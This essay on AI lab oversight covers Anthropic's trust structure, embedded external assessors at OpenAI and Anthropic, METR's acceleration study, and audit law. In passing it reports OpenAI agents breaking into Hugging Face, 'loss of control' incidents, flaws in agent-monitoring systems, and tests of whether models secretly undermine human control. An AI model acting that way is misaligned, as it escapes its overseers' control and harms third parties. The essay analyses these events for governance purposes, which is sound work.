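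Fried and Reiter, with the dispute at Ben & Jerry's in mind, go further and see the termination right as a strength. According to Fortune, they think Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's because it gives investors a way out, although it doesn't remove the conflict between mission and profit. Investors may also be willing to give the guardians more power from the start if they know they can end a disastrous dispute.

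Both sides have a point, and much depends on how hard it is to get the votes to end the Trust. Suppose a safety decision would cost Anthropic $10 billion, and a campaign to end the Trust would cost it $2 billion in legal fees, lost customers and departing staff. By the compliance condition, the company will end the Trust if it can easily win the vote. If it would probably lose, it can't count on that option and has more reason to obey. Requiring 85% of the votes could therefore leave the Trust with considerable authority over divided investors, but very little over founders, employees and investors who all want the same thing.

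The employees could decide such a dispute, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Anthropic's employees also have a lot to lose, and those who aren't founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But The Irish Times reports that some of them have called on the company to train new models more slowly. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need employees' support to overrule the Trust, the employees who want slower training could protect the Trust by refusing to give it.

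The trustees would have to earn that support before a crisis. They could avoid the mistake OpenAI's directors made by explaining their concerns to staff early, as far as confidentiality allows. They would also need to say what they wanted the company to do, because employees can't easily defend a body whose aims they don't know.

Investors can put pressure on Anthropic without a majority of the votes, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. It will have to pay for these with future sales or new money from investors. A long delay to a major model would make it harder to sell products and raise money.

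The share sale roughly indicates how much investors fear the Trust. If they had expected it to block many profitable products, they should have demanded a discount. Anthropic sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had first suggested. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader there, said few of the investment managers who called him had asked about governance. Investors may think the Trust will rarely cost them anything. They may also believe that careful development is good for business, or expect Anthropic to grow so quickly that an occasional delay won't matter.

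If the founders leave and their special share disappears, they will no longer control the elections for the other directors, and the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic then. But if the founders' 50.1% now prevents public stockholders from ending the Trust, that protection will disappear too. The trustees would then have more influence over the board, but also more reason to fear that investors would end the Trust.

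## Outside assessors of AI labs and the laws that may back them

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees depend on the companies they watch for much of what they know about a new model. Outside assessors, who are specialists from other organisations that test AI models or check a company's safety claims, could give them a second opinion. Until recently, these assessors usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let some assessors work inside the companies as embedded assessors, with access to unreleased models, training records and staff.

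A test just before release comes too late to prevent some accidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. An outsider who sees only the model can't tell whether anyone at the company would notice if it misbehaved.

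Nobody can examine an unreleased model unless the lab agrees. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one reason to be lenient, but a lab that dislikes one report can still offer less access for the next. Assessors also need the lab's permission to publish much of their evidence, because it consists of the lab's secrets.

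### OpenAI's first four assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Ten days later the company published the four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on the assessors' announcements.

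| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training to find faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
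| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months to check four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining human control, that tough tests did not provoke such behaviour, that it had not occurred when OpenAI used the models internally, and that a model planning such behaviour would reveal the plan in its written reasoning. Apollo says the right to explain publicly what limited its work was essential to the pilot.

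That right matters because OpenAI controls much of Apollo's access to information. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, although it agreed not to hide data merely because they were unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

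Transluce published the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise it with the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

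This last term could matter more than anything Transluce publishes, because the committee, unlike Transluce, can stop a model's release. If the assessors find a serious fault, the committee will no longer depend entirely on managers to learn of it. But Transluce is judging the company's tests, and the committee would still have to decide whether weak tests justify delaying a product.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before they move between an overseer and the company it examined. Such rules can slow the exchange of staff but don't stop an assessor from hoping for future work. Goodfire shows how close the ties can be. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Mowshowitz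 thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

### How far this was from an employee's access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who wondered why a safety test had changed could search old conversations and ask whoever had objected, whereas an assessor with a list of approved contacts has to know there was an objection before asking about it.

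OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the approved list. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, and secrecy about unreleased models has a real purpose. But Altman had promised a particular level of access, and Transluce states that its own access is "not comparable" to it. OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

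Mowshowitz reports a harsher criticism from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three think the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it dismissed them over improper sharing of information with outside safety researchers. The three may hold a grudge, and the dismissals may have been justified. Either way, employees now have a reason to be careful when they talk to an assessor.

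The arrangement led to a public dispute within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said Apollo had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks continued.

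Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't tell who is right about the details. The audit's scope still matters a great deal for Apollo's conclusions. Records from one stage of training can't establish Apollo's third claim, that models have not tried to undermine control during internal use. Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

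An assessor can embarrass a lab by complaining, as Apollo did, or by leaving. But OpenAI has three assessors besides Apollo, and would lose fairly little if one of the four left. If all four left together, OpenAI would find it much harder to claim that outsiders were checking its work. To act together, the assessors would need to agree in advance on the least access they would accept.

### Anthropic pays its first assessor

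Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and says they will have access comparable to an employee's. Its first is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

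Anthropic's promise therefore offers more access than OpenAI's pilots but creates a larger conflict of interest. Transluce takes no money and sees only part of OpenAI's work. Accenture may see far more, but a harsh report could threaten its other income. Suppose a consulting firm earns $10 million a year from assessing a lab and $200 million from selling the lab's products to its clients. Even if the assessment fee is fixed for years, the firm has a strong reason not to anger the lab. Nobody has shown that this has affected Accenture's judgement, but the experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that its assessors might not notice if it did.

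Anthropic acknowledges that the industry hasn't settled on standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It has also discussed pilots with nonprofits who would use their own money.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

A separate study shows what an outsider can learn with more access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

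METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

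METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the test scores, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The tests also favour tasks with clear answers, and AI may improve faster at these than at messier work.

Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure rose to 1.9 times when it added newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed.

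Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, though. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR discloses this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and describes what is missing as far as it can. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details would have helped rivals go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

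His argument is plausible, which makes the redactions hard to interpret. Unlike the railway that hid its test results, an AI lab has an innocent reason to hide good results as well as bad ones. Readers can see that evidence is missing but can't tell whether it would have alarmed them, so they have to trust METR.

### Has an assessment changed a decision?

In a public review in May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research, partly because the company relied on a weak employee survey. Anthropic still gave METR extensive data that summer, although the company was about to sell shares and may have been especially keen to look open.

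In November METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR can publish that opinion, but Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed and what to do about it.

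On 30 November, 25 days after METR published, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. This waiting period concerns exactly what METR had studied, and Anthropic must have seen METR's conclusions before publication because it redacted the report.

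But Amodei had called for a slower pace on 12 September, while METR was still working, and McCandlish promised new safety steps on the day METR published. Amodei also said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. METR may only have strengthened a decision that Anthropic's leaders already favoured, which would not count as constraining them.

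An earlier pilot at OpenAI had a more direct effect. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it fixed them, though the assessors hadn't verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But a company normally wants to know about such flaws, so the assessors informed OpenAI without constraining it. None of these cases shows a lab giving up something it wanted because an outside assessor objected.

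Assessments can still influence a lab through people outside it. METR's November report led to calls for new laws on AI systems that build more powerful successors. If legislators pass such laws, METR's work may constrain Anthropic and its competitors, even if nobody at Anthropic changed a decision because of it.

### What law can add

A law can give an assessor access that a company can't withdraw. The strongest example is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the broad models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Commission can demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also request access to the source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of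 its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, so an unfavourable assessment can have a consequence that METR can't impose. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, and a model that a lab uses only for its own research may fall outside it. The Hugging Face attack and METR's findings both concerned what happens inside labs before release.

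| Assessment | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, except for computing | OpenAI |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | METR | Anthropic |
| Experts under the EU's AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, backed by fines |

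American states have considered other methods. Illinois's SB 315, for example, provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly requirement would prevent a lab from stopping its audits after a bad report, but compulsory audits can still be dishonest, as they were in Gujarat. Their honesty depends on whether a lab can choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and hire someone else the next year.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers who obtained it would have gained protection in some lawsuits over harm the model caused. Developers could choose among the approved bodies, which would give each body a reason to be lenient, but the attorney general could withdraw approval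 from one that was too lenient. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register helps to exclude bad auditors, but a lab can still choose and pay the registered auditor it prefers.

At the federal level, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies committed themselves to independent external auditors, among other measures, in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as support for that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and it chose all four assessors itself. The accord has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, though it could face political consequences if the White House or the public cared enough.

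A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose information. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and about 80 incidents that the attorney general called a "loss of control". In a civil case, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and to order witnesses to testify, without first getting the company to agree on the scope. But a lawsuit usually examines harm that has already happened, and it may take years.

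### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues propose a broader kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims using secret information, and to examine its internal use of AI, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of increasing assurance, and recommend the first as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. OpenAI's first four assessments are much narrower. As Mowshowitz points out, none of them checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

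A broader audit requires more judgement, so the auditor's independence matters more. One way to protect it is to pool the funding. If every large lab had to pay 0.1% of its annual revenue into a common fund, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would contribute $50 million a year whatever its auditors found. A public body could assign the auditors and pay them from the fund, much as the experimenters did in Gujarat. Contributions would have to be compulsory, since a lab could otherwise punish a critical auditor by leaving the fund.

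Pooled funding would help with dependence like Accenture's, but much less with METR's or Transluce's, since neither takes the lab's money. They need protected access, which could mean a fixed minimum of documents, interviews and computing, a term that the lab can't shorten, and an outside arbitrator for disputes. At present, Transluce's last appeal is to OpenAI's own safety committee. An arbitrator could also read redacted passages and judge whether they contain trade secrets, so the public wouldn't have to rely on the lab's explanation.

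Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a related protection for researchers outside the labs in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Labs would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing. This would help many more people look for faults, but they could examine only what the labs had made available.

Some proposals keep labs as their assessors' customers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggest that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Governments would set the required results and cancel the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver them. Companies would gain from competition between regulators, but governments would have to detect leniency before a disaster revealed it. Amodei's recent framework also includes licensed third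 parties and would let public regulators block a model's training or release.

### Secrets, scarce experts and captured regulators

Labs have good reason to worry that an outside assessor might take a valuable method to a competitor, or that a spy might steal it from the assessor. METR's and Redwood's staff reduced this risk at OpenAI by working under escort on company devices that never left the building. A lab can take such precautions without deciding what assessors investigate or which employees they interview. A government agency could screen the assessors instead, though the lab would then have to trust the agency with secrets too.

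A shortage of experts may be harder to solve. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Annual audits of every large lab would need far more people than these small organisations employ. Labs can pay experts more, and many of the people who know the technology best have worked at a lab or hope to. A pooled fund could raise salaries and train new auditors, but this would take years. If a law required thorough audits before there were enough auditors, the audits might be superficial.

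Letting a regulator choose a lab's auditor would also give the lab more reason to lobby the regulator. The regulator may already depend on labs for technical advice, hire their former staff, or answer to politicians who want to keep a large employer, as California did with OpenAI. Auditors could limit the effect of such pressure by sending their unredacted reports to more than one public body, such as a regulator and a legislative committee, so that no single official could suppress them.
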